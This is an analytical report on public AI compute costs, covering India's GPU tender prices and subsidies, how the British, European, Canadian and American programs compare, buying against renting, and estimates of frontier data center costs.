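These official prices per chip come from MeitY's January 2025 release and its May release, *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

| Chip | On demand, January 2025 | On demand, May 2025 | 12-month contract, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | no bid | ₹323 | no bid |
| AMD MI325X | ₹188 | ₹169 | ₹95 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹210 | ₹168 | ₹185 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹170 | ₹153 | ₹130 |
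| Nvidia H200 SXM | ₹140 | ₹140 | ₹100 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | ₹151 | ₹136 | ₹90 |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹75 | ₹68 | ₹50 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹64 | ₹58 | ₹38 |
| Nvidia L4 | ₹50 | ₹45 | ₹25 |

SXM is the faster version of Nvidia's chips, with direct links between the chips in a server. In May an SXM H100 cost about $1.70 an hour and a B200 about $3.60.

The second round's lower prices are weak evidence that costs fell. The H100, MI325X, A100, L40S and Gaudi 2 all became exactly 10% cheaper, and the MI300X exactly 20%. Cyfuture made all six bids, apparently by subtracting a round percentage from the published January prices. Such bids show how little a supplier will accept to win a place on the panel, but not what a chip costs to run.

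### Where the ₹65 average comes from

Ministers usually quote a single price of ₹65 per chip-hour. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, told parliament it was an average, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026), a release from the government's press office, instead presents it as the price at which all 38,000 "high-end GPUs" are available.

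The figure is probably what users pay after the subsidy. In a written answer to the upper house of parliament, the government put the average L1 price at ₹115 after the first round (Rajya Sabha (2025)). With the full subsidy, that becomes:

₹115 × (1 − 0.4) = ₹69

If all prices had then fallen by 10%, the result would be ₹62, so ₹65 is about the expected price after the second round. The website veda.ng, which has compared the mission's public records, instead points out that ₹65 is close to the full price of small chips such as the L40S.

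With the full subsidy, an H100 costs ₹92 on demand and a B200 ₹194. An H200 costs less than ₹65, but only on a 12-month contract. The official average also seems to give little weight to how many chips of each type there are. Weighting the May on-demand prices by the numbers in IndiaAI's list gives an average of ₹175 before the subsidy and ₹105 after it. This excludes Google's chips, which have no price in either release.

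The L1 price is the right one for a costing, because someone has to pay the part the subsidy covers. A planner who took ₹65 as the cost of an H100-hour would underestimate it by more than half.

### The discounts and the odd rows

The January release compares each L1 price with a "market price". For one H100 SXM, the market price is ₹480 and the discount is 65%. For a server with eight of them, the market price is ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per chip, and the discount is 88%. The L1 price is ₹170 per chip in both cases, so the larger discount comes entirely from a market price per chip that is almost three times as high.

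The same ₹11,208 appears as the market price of a server with eight H100s of the slower PCIe version. Locuz made the lowest bid for that server, ₹9,966, or ₹1,246 per chip, while a single PCIe chip cost ₹252. Locuz also offered Amazon's own chips under Amazon's product names, at the same 11% discount, so it may have been reselling a large cloud company's servers a little below list price. By May another supplier had cut the price of the PCIe server to ₹2,008.

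Other oddities lasted longer. These H200 prices come from the May release and from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide with prices as of March 2026:

| H200 SXM chips in the server | Hourly price, May 2025 | Hourly price, March 2026 | Per chip, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹140 | ₹140 | ₹140 |
| 2 | ₹680 | ₹510 | ₹255 |
| 4 | ₹1,360 | ₹1,020 | ₹255 |
| 8 | ₹1,125 | ₹1,125 | ₹141 |

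In May 2025, renting eight H200s cost less than renting four. A100 prices were just as strange in March 2026, when eight A100s with 40 GB of memory each cost ₹3,176 an hour in total, nearly three times as much as eight with 80 GB.

This is probably because companies bid on each row separately. If only one company bids for a configuration, its quote becomes the L1 price, however high it is. Anyone using Indian prices as a reference should therefore check that the price per chip stays about the same across server sizes. The H100 SXM is priced at ₹153 in every size, and the B200 at ₹323.

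The cost of owning chips is a better benchmark for the tender prices than the official discounts are. The best estimate for Isambard-AI is about £11,000 per chip per year, or £1.26 (roughly ₹140) an hour if the chips are never idle. An Indian supplier with the same costs, charging the L1 price of ₹153 an hour for an H100, would break even only if customers rented more than 90% of its hours. Its costs may be lower, since the British figure includes VAT and expensive electricity, but the L1 price still seems close to cost, with little margin for idle chips.

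### From 10,000 chips to 38,000

The published totals count different things.

| When | Chips | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10,000 | the mission's target |
| January 2025 | 18,693 | chips that the first ten suppliers were to provide |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | chips on offer at L1 prices |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | chips on offer after two rounds |
| June 2025 | over 17,300 | chips installed |
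| March 2026 | 38,231 | chips on offer after three rounds |

The first total is from Business Standard and the last from *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The third round added only about 3,850 chips, including 1,050 of Google's Trillium TPUs, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. IndiaAI's undated list of suppliers adds up to 45,081. In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks", but the March total was hardly higher than before.

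Officials call chips "onboarded" once a supplier has agreed to provide them at the L1 price, even if it has not yet installed them. In June 2025, suppliers had installed about half of the chips on offer. Two of the first ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none and told IndiaAI that they had until August 7, according to Outlook Business.

Even fewer chips were in use. An IndiaAI letter to suppliers, reported by the *Economic Times* and cited by veda.ng, lists 33,099 chips as committed, 12,638 as assigned to users and 7,418 as used, or about 22% of those committed. At another time the portal showed 21,986 chips as assigned, so the share in use may vary widely as large projects start and finish. A supplier that could rent out its H100s only 22% of the time would earn about ₹34 for each hour a chip was available, a quarter of the British cost. This may help explain why suppliers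 asked for permission to sell the same chips abroad at commercial rates, which the government granted.

Yet Indian companies complain that they can't get chips. Founders and investors describe waits of three to four months in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Some of these companies want to buy their own chips, which the public pool doesn't help with. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, argues that the pool's subsidy removes a financial barrier but adds an administrative one, because subsidized hours are scarce and the government has to vet everyone who wants them. It also criticizes the pool's fixed quotas and limited choice of chips.

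Universities make up a small part of the demand. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to companies and 36 to researchers or students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

### What is in the pool

IndiaAI's list breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 37% |
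| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 18% |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 18% |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 12% |
| Nvidia L40S and L4 | 3,581 | 8% |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 3% |
| Amazon Inferentia 2 and Trainium 1 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Nvidia A100, Intel Gaudi 2 and 3 | 924 | 2% |

Most of these chips are well suited to training, but an L4 has only about an eighth of an H200's peak speed at 8 bits, and Inferentia chips are designed to run finished models. CMS Computers and Orient Technologies each offer 700 H100s, 200 Inferentia chips and 100 Trainium chips, for a total of exactly 1,000, the minimum for a bidder in the first round. A joint facility that sets a minimum for its suppliers should state it in computing power, or bidders may fill the quota with their weakest chips.

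The suppliers' data centers are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida, Jamnagar and elsewhere, according to *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, on the mission's implementation. Chips with different owners in different cities can serve thousands of small projects, but a large training run can use only what a single supplier has connected at one site. Yotta has the most chips, 17,408, including 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s. The next largest supplier, Ishan Infotech, has 5,552, and eight of the fourteen suppliers have fewer than 1,500.

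### One training project: Sarvam's 4,096 chips

The start-up Sarvam AI received the largest early allocation. In April 2025 the government chose it from 67 applicants to build a large language model for Indian languages, with 4,096 H100s for six months, according to IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Yotta supplied the chips. Outlook Business puts the project's cost at ₹246.71 crore, or about $27 million. The official price list explains this figure almost exactly:

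4,096 chips × 4,320 hours × ₹139 ≈ ₹246 crore

The ₹139 is the January 2025 L1 price of an H100 on a six-month contract, and 4,320 hours is 180 days. The project cost is therefore only the rent for the chips and excludes Sarvam's other costs of developing the model, such as staff and data.

It is less clear how much of the rent the government paid. Outlook Business reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of the bill, but the same article describes a 100% subsidy for foundation models. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, the whole bill. Both figures could be right if the government gave 40% as a subsidy and the other 60% in some other form. Press reports cited by veda.ng mention convertible debentures, loans that turn into shares and could give the state 1–2% of the company, but those reports link the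 debentures to the subsidy itself.

At 40% utilization, 4,096 H100s running for 180 days would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, around 80 times as many as training GPT-3 took. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. NVIDIA says training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips as that number grew to more than 4,096. A rented cluster can therefore support a substantial training run if one supplier has enough connected chips and one customer gets them for months.

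Sarvam's allocation also casts doubt on the official total of 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, because its 4,096 chips alone would supply 17.7 million chip-hours in 180 days. The official total must leave out most or all of the foundation models' computing, so it shouldn't be used to measure everything the mission has paid for.

### The budget and what the government has spent

The mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.15 billion) over five years. According to the ministerial answer to the lower house, ₹4,563 crore (about $510 million) of this is for computing. Another ₹1,971 crore is for foundation models and ₹1,943 crore is for financing start-ups. Safe and trusted AI gets ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of the budget.

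Yearly allocations have been far lower than the headline sum suggests. The figures below come from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), except for the first year's budget and revised estimate, which come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*.

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised estimate | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | ₹552 crore | ₹173 crore | ₹19 crore |
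| 2025–26 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹800 crore | not yet reported |
| 2026–27 | ₹1,000 crore | not yet set | not yet reported |

By February 9, 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore in total, according to veda.ng, which cites another parliamentary answer. That was less than 4% of the mission's budget, almost two years after the cabinet approved it. Even if the government spends all of the revised 2025–26 estimate and the 2026–27 budget, more than ₹8,500 crore will remain for the last two years. A parliamentary committee has criticized the ministry for failing to get enough money from the finance ministry and for spending slowly, according to ThePrint.

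Spending has been slow partly because the government pays only when people use the chips, and occupancy has been low. If all 38,231 chips had been in use around the clock at the weighted average price of ₹175 an hour, a 40% subsidy would have cost about ₹2,300 crore a year, and the whole computing budget would have lasted only two years.

Reported subsidies are larger than the cash IndiaAI received. Takshashila writes that the government had disbursed over ₹1,100 crore for computing, more than 85% of it to model developers, and IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives the subsidy allocated so far as ₹1,326 crore. IndiaAI can't have paid out ₹1,100 crore by February 2026 if it had received only ₹401 crore, so most of the subsidy was probably a commitment to pay later. A joint facility that rents its chips should record money promised to users separately from money paid to suppliers.

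### The 2026 tenders

The fourth round cut the price of a B200 by another 10%, to ₹290.70 an hour, according to telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026). To take part, companies must match this price and supply at least 1,000 chips within six months.

Some qualified bidders doubt that such prices can last. Parameter reports that memory prices were rising and the rupee was weakening, which raises the cost of imported chips. Bidders also complained that contracts were too short. Membership of the supplier panel lasts 36 months, can be extended by 12, and guarantees no orders. Suppliers have to pay for chips upfront, but customers can leave after a month.

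The government's answer is its plan to buy five years of chip time in the latest round, which is to add 10,000 chips. That is a much larger commitment than a subsidy on used hours. Ten thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours in five years, which would cost:

| Chip and L1 price | Five years of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 at ₹57 | ₹2,500 crore |
| Nvidia H200 at ₹100 (12-month rate) | ₹4,380 crore |
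| AMD MI300X at ₹168 | ₹7,360 crore |
| Nvidia B200 at ₹291 | ₹12,730 crore |

With B200s, the commitment would exceed the mission's entire budget. Users would repay up to 60% of the cost if they rented every available hour, but the remaining ₹5,090 crore would still exceed the mission's computing budget. The government must therefore expect cheaper chips, a large discount for the five-year term, or more money.

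AI Tech Connect's *What Is the IndiaAI Mission?* describes signs that the mission's budget could grow to ₹20,000 crore. But Business Standard still gave it as ₹10,372 crore in October 2026, and a possible increase does not justify signing five-year contracts.

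## Putting the five programs on one scale

The five governments' figures cover different things, periods and chips, so a planner has to convert them before comparing them. The conversion takes six steps:

1. Separate computing from other spending. India's ₹10,372 crore shrinks to ₹4,563 crore, and the €1.53 billion for Europe's first AI factories to €971 million in signed hardware contracts.
2. Separate capital cost from operating cost. For Isambard-AI, the best estimate is £225 million of capital and £75 million for five years of operation.
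3. Convert currencies at a stated date.
4. Convert chips to H100-equivalents.
5. Fix a service life that is the same for every machine.
6. Assume an occupancy.

### The conversion factors

The exchange rates here are $1.25 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar and 90 rupees to the US dollar. The rate for the pound is roughly that of late 2023, when the University of Bristol ordered Isambard-AI, and the others are rounded assumptions for 2026. The date affects the result. TechFinitive converted Isambard-AI's £225 million to about $300 million in July 2025, while the 2023 rate gives $281 million.

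The chip factors below use peak 8-bit speeds without sparsity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the factor for Google's TPUv7, and the others follow from the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 server | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B200 in other servers | 2.3 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1.3 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM, H200 SXM and GH200 | 1.0 |
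| Google Trillium, Intel Gaudi 3 | 0.9 |
| Intel Gaudi 2, Nvidia L40S | 0.4 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 |
| Amazon Inferentia 2 and Trainium 1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Nvidia L4 | 0.1 |

These factors leave out memory, which customers pay for. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, gives hourly rents for September of $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200, based on data from the trading platform Ornn. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and it rents for 39% more. Per H100-equivalent, the B200 rents for about 10% less than the H100.

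The assumed service life is five years, the period of operation that the British grant is meant to fund. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia chips typically last between three and six years. The Ornn figures suggest that old chips can stay valuable for longer than many people expected. The H100 came out in 2022, yet its rent rose by 22% in the month before the report, apparently because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. In a glut, old chips could lose their value much sooner. Modular data centers last longer than the computers inside them. Alam (2024), the project's chief technology officer, gives them a life of 10–15 years, so the one in Bristol could house a second machine.

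Occupancy is the least certain factor. On *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast recorded about a year after the launch, the center's director says Isambard-AI is "full all the time now", while a government official says it was not completely full a few months earlier. If occupancy averaged 60% in the first year and 95% in the next four, the five-year average would be 88%. The comparison below uses 80% to allow for some maintenance and weaker demand.

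### The comparison

In the table, P means paid, C contracted, B budgeted and E estimated. Every figure in the last column is an estimate because it depends on the assumed five years and 80% occupancy. Empty cells mean no reliable figure exists.

| Program | Sum | Years covered | Chips | H100-equivalents | Capital cost per H100-equivalent | Lifetime cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
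| US: NAIRR plan | $2.65 billion (E) | 6 | 64,000–82,000 (E) | 5,000–6,500 (E) | | |
| Britain: Isambard-AI | £225 million (P) + £75 million (E) = $375 million | 5 | 5,448 (P) | 5,448 (P) | $51,600 (P) | $1.96 |
| EuroHPC: four machines with known chip counts | €455 million = $523 million (C) | 6 for IT4LIA | about 10,300 (C) | 26,000 (C) | $20,100 (C) | $1.78 |
| Canada: public supercomputer | C$890 million = $640 million (B) | 7 | | | | |
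| India: rented chips | ₹4,563 crore = $507 million (B) | 5 | 45,081 (C) | 51,000 (E) | | $1.81 for an H100 |

Isambard-AI's £225 million counts as paid because the University of Bristol says the machine has passed its acceptance tests. The European lifetime cost adds electricity to the contract prices, at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier for IT4LIA. It leaves out staff and buildings. The Indian figure is the L1 price of ₹130 an hour for an H100 on a 12-month reservation, divided by 0.8 because the customer also pays for unused reserved hours.

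The American and Canadian rows have no unit costs because neither plan specifies a chip, and the Indian row has no capital cost because private companies own the chips.

Computing power cost much less in the European contracts than in the British one, but part of the gap arises because the British figure covers more. Isambard-AI's $51,600 per chip includes VAT and some site costs. The HPE contract alone, before tax, comes to about $40,400 per chip. The European machines cost about $50,900 per chip, a quarter more, but their chips are 2.5 times as fast, so the price per H100-equivalent is about half that of the HPE contract. Over the machines' lifetimes, an H100-equivalent hour costs about $0.70 in Europe and $1.96 in Britain.

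The European average also covers a wide range, from about $16,500 per H100-equivalent for IT4LIA to $36,000 for MeluXina-AI. IT4LIA's price may be hard to repeat. EuroHPC is paying at most $41,700 per GPU for the complete system, including six years of maintenance. Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates of $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU for Nvidia's large GB200 servers without storage or a wider network, though IT4LIA uses a different server design.

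The price of a bare chip is a poor substitute for any of these figures. Nvidia sold H100s for about $25,000 on average, but Epoch AI finds that a complete server costs around $35,000 per chip. A budget based on chip prices alone would have covered less than half of Isambard-AI's capital cost.

### Buying against renting

Isambard-AI and the Indian tender both have prices for H100-class chips, which makes a direct comparison possible. Over five years, the British machine offers:

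5,448 chips × 8,760 hours × 5 years ≈ 239 million chip-hours

Buying and running the machine costs £300 million, or $375 million, which is $1.57 for each available hour. Renting the same number of hours at the Indian price costs:

239 million × ₹130 ≈ ₹3,100 crore ≈ $345 million

That is $1.44 an hour, so renting appears to be 8% cheaper. The difference is too small to show which option is actually cheaper, because the two prices leave out different costs.

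The Indian price excludes storage. MeitY lists fast storage at ₹1.20 per gigabyte per month. At that rate, 25 petabytes, about what Isambard-AI has, would cost ₹180 crore over five years and raise the rental bill to $365 million. The price also excludes a support team like the one in Bristol. The tender does not offer the ₹130 rate for five years, so a customer would have to renew a 12-month reservation at whatever price then applied.

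The British figure leaves out interest, whereas a supplier has to recover its financing costs through the rent. Spreading the £225 million over five years at 4% interest a year would add about £28 million, or 9% of the lifetime cost. But a buyer exempt from VAT would pay only about $1.39 per available hour, slightly below the Indian rent.

Service life and occupancy matter more than any of these corrections. The next table shows what a used hour on Isambard-AI costs, assuming running costs stay at £15 million a year however busy the machine is.

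| Service life | 100% occupancy | 80% occupancy | 60% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.36 | $2.95 | $3.93 |
| 4 years | $1.87 | $2.33 | $3.11 |
| 5 years | $1.57 | $1.96 | $2.62 |
| 6 years | $1.38 | $1.72 | $2.29 |

Low occupancy raises the cost per used hour of both reserved and purchased GPUs, so it is a reason to rent on demand rather than reserve or buy. An H100 cost ₹170 (about $1.89) an hour on demand in the January 2025 price list. Owning one costs less than that per used hour if occupancy is above 83%.

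Open-market prices are much higher than the Indian ones. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals from specialized cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, Isambard-AI's 239 million hours would cost about $654 million, 74% more than buying and running the machine. With a five-year life, owning would be cheaper than renting at any occupancy above 57%.

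The list prices of large cloud companies can be higher still. Alam used an Amazon price of $118 an hour for eight H100s to value the whole of Isambard-AI at about $80,000 an hour. Over five years that would be $3.5 billion, more than nine times the cost of owning it. A customer of that size would negotiate a discount, so a five-year budget can't be based on the list price. Alam's slides also give a price of over £400 million for an equivalent Nvidia system, but that figure shouldn't be used in a costing because a disclaimer lists ChatGPT responses among the sources.

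Rents also change a great deal over the life of a machine. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The typical range for one-year contracts rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.00–2.70 in March 2026, even as the index held steady. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a surge in demand for AI models. The Indian reservation price of $1.44 was already below the $1.80–2.10 range for one-year contracts when the government announced it in January 2025, so a joint facility outside India shouldn't expect to get that price.

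A buyer today would probably choose newer chips than H100s. The four European machines cost about $1.42 per available chip-hour, excluding staff and buildings. India's latest hourly price for a B200, a chip very similar to theirs, is ₹290.70, or $3.23. If buildings made up a third of total capital cost, the European figure would rise to about $2.00, and owning would still be cheaper than renting above 62% occupancy. These prices favor buying for a facility that expects steady use for five years. Renting makes more sense for a short project, or while the members don't yet know how much computing they need.

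### Common errors

Low-precision speeds are misleading when compared with speeds at another precision. TechFinitive reports 21 exaflops for Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, in the same article as a ranking that lists El Capitan, an American one, at 1.742 exaflops. The 21 exaflops are an 8-bit peak with sparsity, while the ranking uses a 64-bit test, on which El Capitan is eight times as fast as Isambard-AI. Comparing the two published figures directly would make Isambard-AI seem twelve times as fast as El Capitan.

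A popular illustration from the Bristol center's director has the same problem. It says that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation per second, would need 80 years to match one second of Isambard-AI. That is correct for 8-bit calculations with sparsity, but matching one second at the machine's measured 64-bit speed would take about ten months. Even two 8-bit figures may not match. Alam lists the machine's main phase at both 10.4 million trillion and 21 million trillion operations per second, because only the larger figure includes sparsity.

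Chip counts can mislead because they treat small and large chips as equal, as the Indian government's figure of 38,000 "high-end GPUs" does. In IndiaAI's list of suppliers, L4, L40S, Inferentia and Trainium chips make up 11% of the count but only 1–3% of the computing power. Two of the suppliers offer 1,000 chips each, equivalent to only about 740 H100s per supplier. The count can also understate capacity. Yotta's 8,192 B200s are equivalent to about 18,600 H100s, which is why the whole pool has more H100-equivalents than chips.

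What counts as one chip can be unclear too. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each GPU separately, so Epoch AI takes the figure to mean 3 million GPUs.

Multi-year sums are easily mistaken for annual ones. Zigzag Digital Associates (2025), a blog, writes that "across 2025" Britain is investing up to £750 million in the Edinburgh supercomputer, and compares this with the £225 million that Isambard-AI cost. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) describes the £750 million as the estimated cost of building the machine and operating it for five years, including a contingency. The comparable figure for Isambard-AI is therefore £300 million, which makes the Edinburgh project 2.5 times as expensive rather than 3.3 times. The machines themselves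 are closer in price, at £300–330 million for Edinburgh and £211 million for Isambard-AI's HPE contract, both including VAT.

Overlapping announcements can inflate a total even more. Since 2023 the British government has announced:

- £100 million for an AI Research Resource
- £300 million for the resource's first phase
- £225 million for Isambard-AI
- £1 billion to expand the resource
- up to £750 million for Edinburgh
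- £36 million for Cambridge
- up to £2 billion for public computing until 2030.

These add up to about £4.4 billion, but most of them overlap. According to UKRI, the £300 million tripled the earlier £100 million, so it includes that sum. Isambard-AI belongs to that first phase, although TechFinitive counts its £225 million as part of the £1 billion. Narayan told Parliament that the £2 billion would pay for both the Edinburgh machine and the expansion. In another written answer, Baroness Lloyd of Effra included the £36 million for Cambridge in that expansion. Without the overlaps, the total is at most £2.3 billion.

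## What a frontier training cluster costs

The largest known AI data center in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. It has cost around $47 billion. This figure and most of those below are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that covers 99 AI data centers.

### The five largest sites

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
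|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | about $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | about $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | about $24 billion |

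The power and computing figures come from Epoch AI's database as of November 23, 2026. The costs for New Carlisle and Abilene are from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The other three costs use Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Lower figures for Colossus 2 still appear in some sources. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 megawatts, 1.11 million H100-equivalents and $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still used the 946-megawatt figure in early November, and so ranked New Carlisle as the largest site.

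*Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI is approaching 1.44 million GPUs. That figure counts chips across the whole company, and it is close to the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 only by coincidence. With Blackwell chips, 1.475 million H100-equivalents are only about 580,000 GPUs.

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's.

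Some of these sites are still growing. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts and $58 billion in early 2027, and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 megawatts and $72.9 billion a year later. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any site Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and would cost about $86 billion at the standard rate. Plans this far ahead are unreliable. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) expected the most expensive site to exceed $100 billion on completion.

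### From satellite pictures to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center reveals how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans on satellite images. It then estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

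The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in the building's permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

Permits can also help estimate how much power a site uses. Backup diesel generators need an air quality permit, and the application usually lists their number and size. Companies often install enough generators to power the whole site, though this is less common at the largest sites.

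If the chips are known, Epoch AI works from their number, which it considers more reliable than working from power. If they aren't, it assumes that the owner installed the kind of chip it was buying about three months earlier, and estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each one needs.

The evidence for the three largest sites varies a lot in quality. It is strongest for Colossus 2, because SpaceX described the hardware in the filing for its stock market listing. The filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", then 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts, then at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers and adds its usual 14%:

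(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

440,000 chips × 2.53 H100-equivalents ≈ 1.11 million

The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900, so the three methods agree to within about 10%. These checks cover the August estimate, not the 300 megawatts Epoch AI has added since.

Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes the last two opened around November 1, because the eighth building looked about as finished in March as the third had seven months before it opened. If the last two have not opened yet, the site has 764,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Prometheus.

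New Carlisle is the hardest to check because it has no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI instead dates each building mainly from its roof, assuming that chips are running some months after the roof is complete. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. This supports the early part of the timeline, since it fits the seven buildings that Epoch AI had counted as open.

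### How wrong the estimates could be

Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, the range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The range for the computing capacity of record-setting sites is narrower, a factor of 1.3, and their estimated opening dates should be right to within three months. The ranges for Colossus 2 and Abilene still overlap, so the order of the top three is less certain than their approximate size.

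Epoch AI could also have missed a site. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30–79%. It looks for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller ones. Its coverage is weaker outside the United States, but the one large Chinese site it has studied closely, Huawei's in Horinger, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

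The cost estimates have no stated margin of error. They inherit the uncertainty about power and add uncertainty about the price per watt.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's cost model is a single multiplication:

capital cost = IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt

Of the $38 billion, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. By this estimate, Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per chip in August, including $56,000 for servers and networks. EuroHPC's recent machines cost about $51,000 per chip without buildings, so the estimate is plausible.

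The same rate applies to every site, whichever chips it contains, which gives $48,000 per H100-equivalent for New Carlisle and $31,000 for Abilene. The real gap may be smaller. Amazon designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, so New Carlisle could have cost less than the model's estimate. Abilene is the better guide to what another buyer would pay for computing capacity.

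Estimates per gigawatt are hard to compare because some count IT power and others the power of the whole facility.

| Estimate | Per gigawatt of facility power | Per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $29 billion | |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion (probably) | |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | $41 billion | $49 billion |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | $30 billion | $38 billion |

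Epoch AI's own figure has hardly changed in a year. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) breaks down an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein as $5.9 million for each rack (cabinet) of 72 Nvidia GPUs, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, and dividing a gigawatt among them gives 169 kilowatts each. Such a rack draws less than that alone, so Bernstein probably counted cooling too.

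*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), by an economist at Columbia Business School, gives the highest estimate in the table. It prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for IT equipment, $2.2 billion for the data center and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. About a third goes to buildings and power, as in Epoch AI's model, but both this third and the IT equipment cost nearly 30% more per gigawatt of IT power. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes Nvidia's GB300 racks throughout, whereas Epoch AI uses an average for all hardware. At his prices, Abilene would have cost about $41 billion instead of $31 billion.

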